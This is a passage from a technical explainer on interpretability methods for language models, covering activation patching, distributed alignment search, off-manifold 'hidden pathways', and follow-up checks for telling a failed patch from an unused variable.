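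Another experiment makes curvature a less likely explanation for at least some of the failures. Dalton took the eight tokens just before the model worked out the column and replaced their layer 27 activations with those from another problem. None of the 64 pairs produced the predicted answer. Each replacement was a complete, natural activation for that layer, so the failure can't be explained by off-manifold activations at the patch. Perhaps the model reads the carry from tokens outside those eight, since it writes out its reasoning and may already have stated the carry. The replacements may also have brought in other information from the source problem, as in the toy example. In either case, fitting a better curve wouldn't help.

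### When a failed patch is fair evidence

If a researcher can blame curvature for every failed patch, no patch can show that a network doesn't use a variable. Allowing curved edits might solve this. The researcher passes the activation through a flexible invertible function, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and maps it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tried this with a small invertible neural network in place of the DAS rotation. In a three-layer network trained on the matching-pairs task, IIA fell substantially at the third layer with the linear version but stayed near its maximum at every layer with the flexible one.

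The flexible version's success at the third layer doesn't show that the trained network still holds its two comparisons separately there. The network may already have merged them into an answer, in which case the linear failure was not a false alarm. The flexible version also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, on a task where chance is about 50%. In a second task, a language model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. The flexible version reached near-perfect IIA on language models with random weights, and could also match the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. In the odds calculation, passing a test that nearly every network passes barely shifts the odds.

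Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some flexible function makes the network match the algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always give different activations. A flexible enough function can then effectively map the two activations back to the inputs that produced them, and output a new activation that leads to the required answer. They call this extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a function from limited data.

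Linear patching has this problem to a lesser degree. In a language model with 410 million parameters, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100% only after full training. Because a linear patch can fail, its IIA can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

Allowing non-linear edits can still be reasonable if the researcher restricts them in advance. The matched edit for recurrent networks followed from a specific guess about the gates, and it could fail. On the small networks that didn't receive their own outputs, it worked only 24% and 41% of the time. It worked on the large networks, but linear swaps worked there too, so its success alone doesn't identify the code. To identify it, Csordás and colleagues also needed evidence from the gates and the failed swaps.

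A failed linear patch is fair evidence against a variable when researchers have good reason to think the patch would have worked if the network used the variable. They might know that the variable has a flat representation, or have shown that the method works on a similar network, as in the 64-unit control. Even with that control, the failure showed only that the network didn't store the tokens, or pairs of them, in separate linear subspaces, not that it ignored them.

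A failed patch often supports only the weaker claim that the variable is "not linearly encoded". Curvature doesn't undermine this claim, which means only that no flat swap can change the variable on its own. The claim is also enough for many purposes. For example, someone who wants to control a model by swapping a subspace needs to know whether a linear edit at that layer will work. If a well-run patch fails, they can act on that result without knowing whether the variable is curved, shares its subspace with another variable, or is absent.

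## Can an off-manifold patch give the expected answer for the wrong reason?

A patch may change the output as the hypothesis predicts because it switches on a part of the network that natural activations never use. IIA measures only the output, so this patch still counts as a success. Grant and colleagues call divergence from natural activations "pernicious" when it misleads in this way and "harmless" when it doesn't affect the researcher's claim.

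### Divergence that later layers ignore

In the simplest harmless case, the patch doesn't change the next layer's output. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$ for some vector $v$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$, so a patch can move the activation any distance along $v$ without affecting anything downstream. For example, if the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two numbers, replacing (3, 4) with (10, −3) leaves that output the same, even if no natural activation contains a 10.

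Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the rest of the network. A change belongs to the "behavioural null-space" if adding it to any activation in a chosen set leaves the output the same. Suppose the network stores two variables, $a$ and $b$, and uses only the sign of $b$. On natural inputs the two rise together, so $(a, b)$ might be (1, 2) or (3, 6). Patching $b$ from the first input into the second gives (3, 2), which no natural input produces, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive.

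Whether divergence from natural activations matters depends on the claim. Replacing (3, 4) with (10, −3) is harmless if the claim is about what the layer computes, but not if the claim is about how much each number contributes to the sum. Similarly, a patch that gives the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use is still good evidence that a particular vector controls the answer, but poor evidence about how the model reaches that answer without the patch.

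### A unit that only the patch activates

Grant and colleagues give a small example of pernicious divergence. The circuit takes four numbers and has three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The circuit adds the three units and outputs "class A" if the total is positive and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, labeled A1, A2, B1 and B2. The class-A mean minus the class-B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and a researcher adds this vector to the class-B activations to turn them into class A.

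| Activation | Values | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The patch succeeds both times, but patched B1 gets its answer entirely from $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. Natural class-A activations use $u_1$ or $u_2$ instead, so this success gives no evidence about how the circuit normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues call a unit or circuit like this a hidden pathway.

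Patched B2 is less clear-cut because its answer comes from $u_1$, which A1 also uses. But the first two inputs contribute exactly 0.5 to $u_1$, which the bias cancels, so the answer is positive only because of $h_4$, which is 0.5 here and zero in every class-A activation. Checking which units are active would therefore miss that this activation is unnatural.

Grant and colleagues also project the patched activations onto the convex hull of class A, which here is the segment from A1 to A2. The answer then no longer flips, and they take this as confirmation that divergence had caused the flip. This test is weaker than it looks because the projection does more than switch off $u_3$. It also moves both patched activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the segment and the only point in the hull that the circuit doesn't classify as class A. The total is exactly zero there and positive everywhere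 else on the segment. The midpoint is the average of class A, and it fails for much the same reason that the centre of the weekday circle isn't a weekday.

### Changes that show only in other contexts

A hidden pathway may also have side effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a number $c$ that stands for the context, and three output scores:

$$s_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad s_B = 0.25, \qquad s_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

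The highest score wins, and the earlier letter wins a tie. For patched B1, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are both 0.25 and $s_C$ is $c - 0.5$. The circuit therefore answers A as long as $c$ is at most 0.75, and C above that. On natural activations $u_3$ is zero, so C can win only if $c$ is greater than 1.25. (Grant and colleagues put this limit at 1, which understates the problem slightly.)

A researcher who tests the patch only at $c = 0$ always gets the expected answer, but for any $c$ between 0.75 and 1.25 the patch gives an answer that no natural activation would give. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would mean testing every context, which isn't feasible for a language model.

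### Two inert directions that work together

The ReLU circuit has a hidden pathway because its designers put one there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that subspace swaps can create such a pathway in ordinary language models, and that DAS can find it. For a swap along one direction to work, the direction has to differ between the base and source runs, and changing it has to affect the output. A direction that the network really uses has both properties. But a researcher can also get them by adding together two directions that each have only one:

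- A disconnected direction differs between the runs, but the later layers ignore it.
- A dormant direction would affect the output if it changed, but it is about the same in both runs.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (always 0), and the third carries the number to the output. A base input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base value of the third unit with the source value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

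We can also swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The source is 4 higher than the base in the first unit, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the two units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. IIA would be 100%, even though the direction doesn't include the third unit, which carries the number in this network.

The natural activations $(x, 0, x)$ lie on a straight line, so no curvature is involved. The patch leaves that line because it changes the first unit without changing the third, as in the earlier example of the slanted segment.

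Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". According to earlier work, attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to select the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every part of the network adds its output. The layer 8 feed-forward block lies between the two groups of heads, but the earlier work found that it contributed little.

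The researchers trained DAS to find one direction among the 3,072 hidden units of that block and another in the residual stream just after it. They swapped the activations along each direction between pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names. Without a swap, the model's raw score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong name by about 3.5 on average, or odds of 33 to 1. The table shows how far each swap reduced this gap. A reduction of over 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average, as intended.

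| Swap | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name-choosing heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
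| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect in the feed-forward block depends on the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect by itself. Swapping the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in the original answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in both checks, so Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful.

A feed-forward block has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix reduces the block's 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found a stronger one after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned.

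Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, a swap along one direction could change the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole block changed little. This may explain an earlier finding by other researchers that a method that edits facts by making a small change to a block's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to a patch along a single direction, so it too could work by activating a dormant pathway.

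### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the Stanford researchers behind DAS, accepts that the geometry will be common but rejects the word "illusion". It argues that these directions are facts about how the network represents information, and that a good method should find them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that good directions can fail Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. The test removes whatever part of a direction the later weights ignore and checks whether the swap still works. In the toy network, Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit's direction faithful, but the output weights (0, 2, 1) ignore part of it. When Wu and colleagues remove that part and repeat the swap from 1 to 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the test.

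This result depends on whether the experimenter rescales the direction before the swap. The swap formula assumes a direction of length one, but the direction left after the removal is shorter. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it would make the apparent illusion larger. But a swap along the rescaled direction gives an output of exactly 5, because it copies the one quantity that the output depends on. The table compares the test on the two directions.

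| What the experimenter removes | Third unit's direction | Combined direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first unit's part | 5 | 1 |
| Everything the output weights ignore, no rescaling | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Everything the output weights ignore, with rescaling | 5 | 5 |

Removing every component that the output weights don't read never singles out the combined direction, and without rescaling, the faithful direction even does worse. Removing only the first unit's component does separate the two directions, but this relies on treating the individual units as the natural axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer would make the combined direction the faithful one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the toy example doesn't justify the test, though not for the reason in their footnote. The test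 is more informative in GPT-2, where the output weights read 768 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. They read the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right and DAS reached an IIA of around 85% on another model in their earlier work. They point out that the gap between the two names' scores can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. This example doesn't describe GPT-2 on these prompts very well. If a gap of 3.5 fell by 46.7%, the odds in favour of the right name would drop from 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large change for one block even though it rarely flips the answer.

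Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so DAS only had to find a direction that produced one particular answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the paper, says the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is an author of both this version and the reply, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

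Whether to call the result an "illusion" matters less than what someone concludes from the swap. The whole-block swap is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses the layer 8 feed-forward block to pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues mention that the block could instead contain two subspaces that both carry the order and always cancel out. Wu and colleagues would find such hidden structure interesting, but if the two subspaces always cancel, they make no difference to any natural output.

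### Pathways planted in four language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the right reason, so it is hard to test methods for identifying them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen solve this by planting hidden pathways in models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, some of them on unmodified models.

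They mainly used two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In both tasks, the variable has two values.

Each planted unit reads one direction in the input of a feed-forward block some layers after the patch. It switches on only when the activation extends further along this direction than on any prompt in the benchmark, so the units stay off on every natural prompt and the model's answers don't change. When a unit switches on, it pushes the model towards or away from an answer. In three versions of the experiment, the pathway pushes some individual unit or neuron outside its normal range. In the fourth, "in-range" version, it spreads the push over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only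 the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen then ran each patched model once with the pathways on and once with them off. If a patch gave the expected answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They asked whether any measure could pick out these cases among the successful patches, and scored each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for random guessing. Below 0.5, the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

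The distance to the nearest natural activation and the local PCA distance, both measured at the patch, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task. A score of 0.21 means that the genuine success was further from the natural activations than the false one in 79% of pairs. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on the agreement task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often need a larger change.

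The same distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying, among all patches, those whose answer came mostly from a planted pathway. They give some information about the pathways, but don't show which successful patches to trust. In a small synthetic network, thresholds low enough to catch 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

In their own test, Liu and Chen examine activity further downstream. They record each neuron's normal range in the later feed-forward blocks, using natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then rerun the patched model with every neuron forced back into its range and measure how much of the gap between the two answers disappears. If the answer depended on unusual activity, much of the gap should disappear. On the three versions in which single units left their normal range, scores on this test were between 0.82 and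 1.00.

These high scores partly follow from how the test is set up. When the planted units are new units that are always zero on natural prompts, forcing them back into range switches them off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success. They call these versions sanity checks and treat the in-range version as the real test. The table shows AUROCs for the in-range version, and its last column is for a variant that first moves each layer's activation towards similar natural activations.

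| Model | Task | Local PCA distance | Downstream test | Variant with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
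| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The projection helps in most cases, but no measure worked on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B. Individual scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, one AUROC fell by 0.21 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

When hidden pathways exist, DAS tends to find them. On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the first three kinds of pathway, and in 81% to 100% of its successes, most of the effect came from the planted units. DAS is trained to produce the predicted answer, and the planted pathway was often the easiest way to produce it. On the agreement task, this share varied by model, from 0.2–7% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

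Another experiment restricted DAS so that it could not use the main directions in which natural activations vary, or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If the network's real signal lies in those directions, this version should fail. On the gender task, it still succeeded 8% to 26% of the time, and 76% to 100% of those successes relied mostly on planted pathways.

One experiment on GPT-2 added a penalty during training for pushing later layers away from natural activations. With the penalty, the share of ordinary DAS successes on the gender task that relied on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted version of DAS, where 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. A penalty can lead DAS back to the real mechanism only if that mechanism is within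 the search space.

### Do unmodified models do this?

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore ran the downstream test on unmodified models. They forced neurons back into range and counted the successes that lost more than a typical natural gap. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes did so in any model or task. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS that excluded only the largest direction of variation and the original DAS direction succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range activity.

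The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. On the agreement task, about 30% of its successes relied on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 with one direction of variation excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). All of these successes came from patching the final token at layer 20. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of its attempts, so they make up about 2% of its attempts.

Liu and Chen call these only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes because they can't switch off an unknown pathway to check. The activity came from neurons that are also active on natural prompts but were driven beyond their usual range, not from normally silent ones. Forcing neurons back into range can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the measurement. The share also fell to 2 of 55 when they excluded 32 directions, which is another reason for caution. If restricted DAS uses unnatural routes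 because it can't access the real signal, we'd expect the share to rise as more of the signal becomes unavailable.

The near-zero rates elsewhere also don't rule out successes through the wrong mechanism. In models with planted pathways, the same count caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which single units left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed in range. We can therefore conclude that standard patches on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons going out of range. They might still depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values, nearly all of which this test would miss.

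### What carries over to curved variables?

All of these experiments use two-valued variables or straight lines of activations, so applying their results to curved representations is an inference. The basic mechanism applies there too, because it requires only that a patched activation lie outside the set of natural activations and that a later unit respond to it.

On the weekday circle, suppose a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1.45)$. On a circle of radius 1, $x + y$ is at most 1.41, so no weekday activates the unit. Copying Monday's $x$ coordinate into Wednesday gives (1.00, 0.97), and the unit outputs 0.52. Without the unit, the model would answer "Tuesday", the nearest day. If the unit's output strongly raises the model's score for Monday, the model answers "Monday", as the researcher predicted. Of the six swaps that copy Monday's $x$ into another day, four would now give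 Monday instead of two. The researcher would then have what looks like stronger evidence that the model encodes weekdays in one dimension, although it uses two.

Interpolation is safer in one respect. If a unit reads the patched activation directly and is silent on all natural activations, it is also silent on any weighted average of them, because the unit's input at the average is the average of its natural inputs, none of which is positive. Moving along a straight line between two days, or replacing an activation with the mean, therefore can't switch on a hidden unit in the very next layer. (This holds only approximately in language models, which rescale the activation before each block.)

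Interpolation can still switch on a hidden unit further downstream. In the cone example, each of the seven day detectors subtracts 0.8 from how far the activation extends towards its day on a circle of radius 1. On a natural weekday, one detector outputs 0.2 and the rest output zero. Suppose a later unit computes 0.1 minus the sum of the detectors, so it stays off on every weekday. Halfway between Monday and Friday, the activation has a radius of 0.22, so all seven detectors output zero and the later unit switches on. If that unit happens to raise the model's output for Friday, the patch seems to have changed the day to Friday.

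Curvature could also push DAS toward such units. If a variable needs two directions and a researcher lets DAS swap only one, DAS can't make the faithful swap, much as in Liu and Chen's restricted version. Training still rewards any direction that produces the right outputs. By analogy, using too small a subspace for a curved variable should make DAS more likely to produce the right outputs through the wrong mechanism, but Liu and Chen's experiments don't test this.

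Their finding about distances may not carry over to an idealised weekday circle. Swapping the whole plane there lands exactly on a natural activation, so a genuine success would have a distance of zero, while a one-axis success usually wouldn't. Distance could therefore separate the two quite well. But it would also flag the steered Thursday at radius 2.93, even though a downstream reader that depends only on the angle would correctly classify it as Thursday.

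The closest evidence from real curved variables comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who added a penalty to keep their search away from activations of unusual length. Their experiment didn't show whether such activations work through hidden units.

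## How can an experimenter tell a bad patch from an unused variable?

A patch can fail for several reasons, and a few follow-up experiments can rule some of them out. It makes sense to test first whether the network uses the variable at that layer and token, because if it doesn't, there is little point in checking whether the edit landed on the curve.

### Replace the whole activation

The researcher first copies the source run's entire activation into the base run at the same layer and token. The model produced this activation at that site in the source run, so a failure can't come from an off-manifold activation there, although the copied activation may still be inconsistent with the rest of the base run.

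It helps to choose a pair of prompts for which each explanation predicts a different answer. Suppose the base prompt is "Two days from Monday is" (Wednesday) and the source prompt is "Three days from Friday is" (Monday). If the patch changes only the starting day, the model should add two days to Friday and answer Sunday, which neither unpatched run gives.

| Answer after replacing the whole activation | Likely explanation |
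|---|---|
| Wednesday | The later layers don't need the starting day from this site, or also get it from elsewhere |
| Sunday | The site carries the starting day but not the number of days to add |
| Monday | The site carries both, or already holds the finished answer |
| Anything else | The site matters, but the new activation clashes with the rest of the base run |

If the answer is nearly always Wednesday, a failed subspace swap at this site isn't evidence about the variable's shape. The researcher should try other tokens, earlier layers and several tokens at once before concluding anything about the variable. If a subspace swap changes the answer where the full replacement doesn't, the researcher should suspect a hidden pathway, as with the feed-forward block in GPT-2.

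### Widen the subspace one dimension at a time

If swapping the whole activation changes the output but swapping a one-dimensional subspace fails, the researcher can train DAS again with two dimensions, then three, and so on. On the idealised weekday circle, the swap works for 14 of 42 pairs with one dimension and for all 42 with two. This jump shows that the network uses the variable and that the first subspace was too small.

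Real scores may rise more gradually. On the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a swap might improve a little with each of the six or so dimensions. A gradual rise that levels off after a few dimensions still suggests a small subspace.

If the score rises only when the swap covers hundreds of dimensions, the swap nearly replaces the whole activation, and the researcher hasn't isolated the variable. If the score stays low at every width below the full one, the search found no linear subspace that carries the variable separably. Curvature alone doesn't explain these low scores, unless the curve's position depends on something outside the curve's span.

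### Write in a natural point

The researcher can also replace the old value with one that the network produces by itself. To change Monday to Friday, they would set the weekday coordinates to their average over Friday prompts, instead of shifting them with a steering vector. If this works and the shift didn't, the network uses the variable at this site and the shift moved the activation off the manifold.

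If both edits fail but patching the whole activation works, the subspace may be wrong, or the later layers may combine the weekday plane with context stored outside it. To test whether context is the cause, the researcher can take the Friday coordinates from a copy of the base prompt with only the day changed. This removes the mismatch between two unrelated sentences, which Gupta and colleagues found to be large.

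But matching the context weakens the experiment in another way. The source and base now differ only in the day, so the predicted answer is the same as the source's own answer. Any swap that includes the day then succeeds, however much else it copies. An experimenter therefore needs matched pairs to test whether an edit lands in a suitable place, and pairs that differ in several variables to test whether it changes only one.

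### Compare distances with natural ones

The distance from a patched activation to natural Friday activations means little without a baseline. An experimenter can get a simple one by holding out some of the natural activations, measuring how far each lies from the rest, and comparing the patched activations' distances with that range. These distances are best measured inside the subspace that the patch edits, because variation in other directions can hide the displacement.

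A patched activation within the natural range can still hold the wrong value. On the idealised circle, copying Monday's x coordinate into Wednesday gives a point near Tuesday. If each day's activations scatter by 0.23 radii in every direction, about 18% of natural Tuesday activations lie further from the centre of their cluster than this point does. The distance check would therefore pass the patch even though it produced the wrong day.

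A failed patch is more informative when the patched activation is within the natural range, because the later layers received an ordinary activation. Outside that range, the edit itself may have caused the failure, though later layers can ignore many displacements. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the part of the divergence outside the null-space, which can affect the output. Distance at the patch is an even weaker check on successful patches, because it was a poor detector of successes that relied on planted pathways.

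### Try other contexts

Grant and colleagues also recommend testing whether an intervention depends on context. If a patch fails with one sentence template but works with others, the model uses the variable and something about that template interferes. If the patch works only with the template used to train DAS, DAS may have fitted details of those prompts, or the patch may have worked through a hidden pathway. If it fails in every context at a site where replacing the whole activation works, a mismatch with one particular context is unlikely to be the cause.

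When the output has several parts, a good test also checks the ones that should stay the same. In multi-digit addition, for example, changing one carry should often change only one digit of the answer.

### What widening costs

If we replace every activation at a layer, at all tokens, with its value from the source run, the later layers receive the same input as in that run, so the model gives the source's answer. This patch succeeds under any hypothesis that predicts that answer, so its success can't identify a variable.

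The table extends the weekday example to a hypothetical case in which the model stores the number of days to add along one direction outside the weekday plane and the two runs start from different days.

| Swap | Runs add the same number of days | Runs add different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the weekday plane | 33% | 33% |
| Whole weekday plane | 100% | 100% |
| Plane and the direction for the number of days | 100% | 0% |
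| Everything | 100% | 0% |

In the second column, the score rises and stays at its maximum, so a researcher can't tell whether two dimensions or 4,096 are the right choice. In the third, the score falls as soon as the swap copies too much. A score that rises and then falls is the best evidence that a subspace holds one variable and little else, and researchers can get it only from pairs whose predicted answer differs from both runs' own answers.

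### A wide swap that still failed

Dalton's search for the carry in addition problems met this requirement, because copying everything from the source problem would not generally have produced the predicted answer. He trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems at four layers and two token positions, then used another 256 pairs to choose the best version. Both models below did best at layer 7, just before the model computed the column.

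| Measure | Before the last two training stages | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, of 4,096 | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| Predicted answer on the 256 tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer on 64 new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The swaps replaced about half of the activation and still rarely changed the carry. In the earlier model, the swap often changed digits it should have left alone, so the subspace held something the model uses, even if it wasn't the carry by itself. The width also isn't a reliable estimate of how many dimensions the carry needs. Both widths are close to half of the activation, and if the search began there, training may hardly have changed them.

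Replacing whole activations at eight tokens of layer 27 didn't work either, although Dalton had picked that site by screening 31 layers and spans of one, two and eight tokens on 16 problems. Across the 64 test pairs, the average change in preference for the predicted digit was almost zero, and the model preferred that digit in 42% of them. By the first check above, the carry experiment should stop here, because there is no good evidence that the chosen site controls the carry.

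The result was slightly different on 15 pairs of naturally written solutions, where the same replacement raised the odds of the predicted digit by a factor of about 1.3 compared with a control that copied activations from the same problem. Dalton calls this exploratory because the sample was small and the main test had already failed, but it suggests that the result depends on the context.

In his steering test, Dalton moved the activation along a carry probe's direction to the average position for the opposite carry. As a control, he also moved it equally far along three random directions perpendicular to the probe's. Moving it along the probe's direction worked no better than moving it along the random ones. A researcher who compared the result only with the unedited model could have mistaken the general effect of disturbing the activation for an effect of the carry.

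Dalton writes that these failures don't rule out that a working intervention on the carry exists, or that the same methods would find one in other settings. He also suggests that the mechanism could change with how the model reasons through a problem. The probes' accuracy limits what we can expect from this variable. At the last prompt token, they identified the incoming carry 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

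### Why a flexible map doesn't solve the problem

If flat swaps fail on curved variables, it is tempting to let the search bend. A flexible invertible function in place of the DAS rotation could, in principle, unroll a circle into a line. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that some such function can match any network to any algorithm for the same task rests on five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, meaning that one could number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with all possible texts.
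- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with a spare coordinate in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds an invertible function for each layer, roughly as follows:

1. Each activation identifies its input, so the function can compute the algorithm's variables from it and put each in its own coordinate. The spare coordinate keeps enough information to recover the rest.
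2. Swapping a coordinate gives a new combination of values. There are only countably many such combinations, because there are only countably many inputs.
3. For each new combination, the algorithm dictates an output. The network has uncountably many activations that lead to that output, so there are always some left over.
4. The inverse function sends each new combination to one of these unused activations.

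The inverse function therefore works as an answer table, whether or not the network computes anything like the algorithm's variables.

In the proof, the swaps always land on activations that no ordinary input produces. Keeping these activations near the manifold doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting, so a distance check might not expose it. If a natural activation leads clearly to some answer, all the activations in a small region around it lead to the same answer. The function could send the swaps to unused activations in such regions, as close to the natural ones as we like.

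The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the earlier results on networks with random weights show that the problem extends beyond these networks. On the matching-pairs task, only the most complex function scored well on an untrained network, and simpler ones did so only as training progressed. In the task of naming who receives an object, Sutter and colleagues tested whether the model tracks if the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B met, A gave it to B") or ABBA.

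The flexible function matched this hypothesis to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, and training lowered their IIA, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer function gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including the start.

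The flexible function failed when the people's names in the test set didn't appear in training, so it had partly memorised the names. A low score also doesn't prove that the activations lack a variable. For one algorithm that just copies the first input, IIA stayed near 50% even with the flexible function, although other experiments suggested that the activations do contain that input. Sutter and colleagues attribute the low score to the function's limited capacity.

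A researcher who still wants to search with a complex function can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and test the function on new names or templates. If the search works equally well on the untrained copy, its success on the trained network isn't evidence about what that network does. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how complex the function may be. They point out that researchers never settled the same dispute over probes, and they advise deciding case by case.

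### Fit the curve to natural activations alone

Wurgaft and colleagues use a non-linear edit with much less freedom. They fit a curve only to natural activations, before any intervention, and don't train it to produce the predicted outputs, so it can't become a lookup table for the answers. In an untrained network, a curve would still pass through the average activation for each answer, but writing its points into the network shouldn't produce the right weekdays, because the network's outputs don't depend on the right answer. An accidental success is therefore unlikely.

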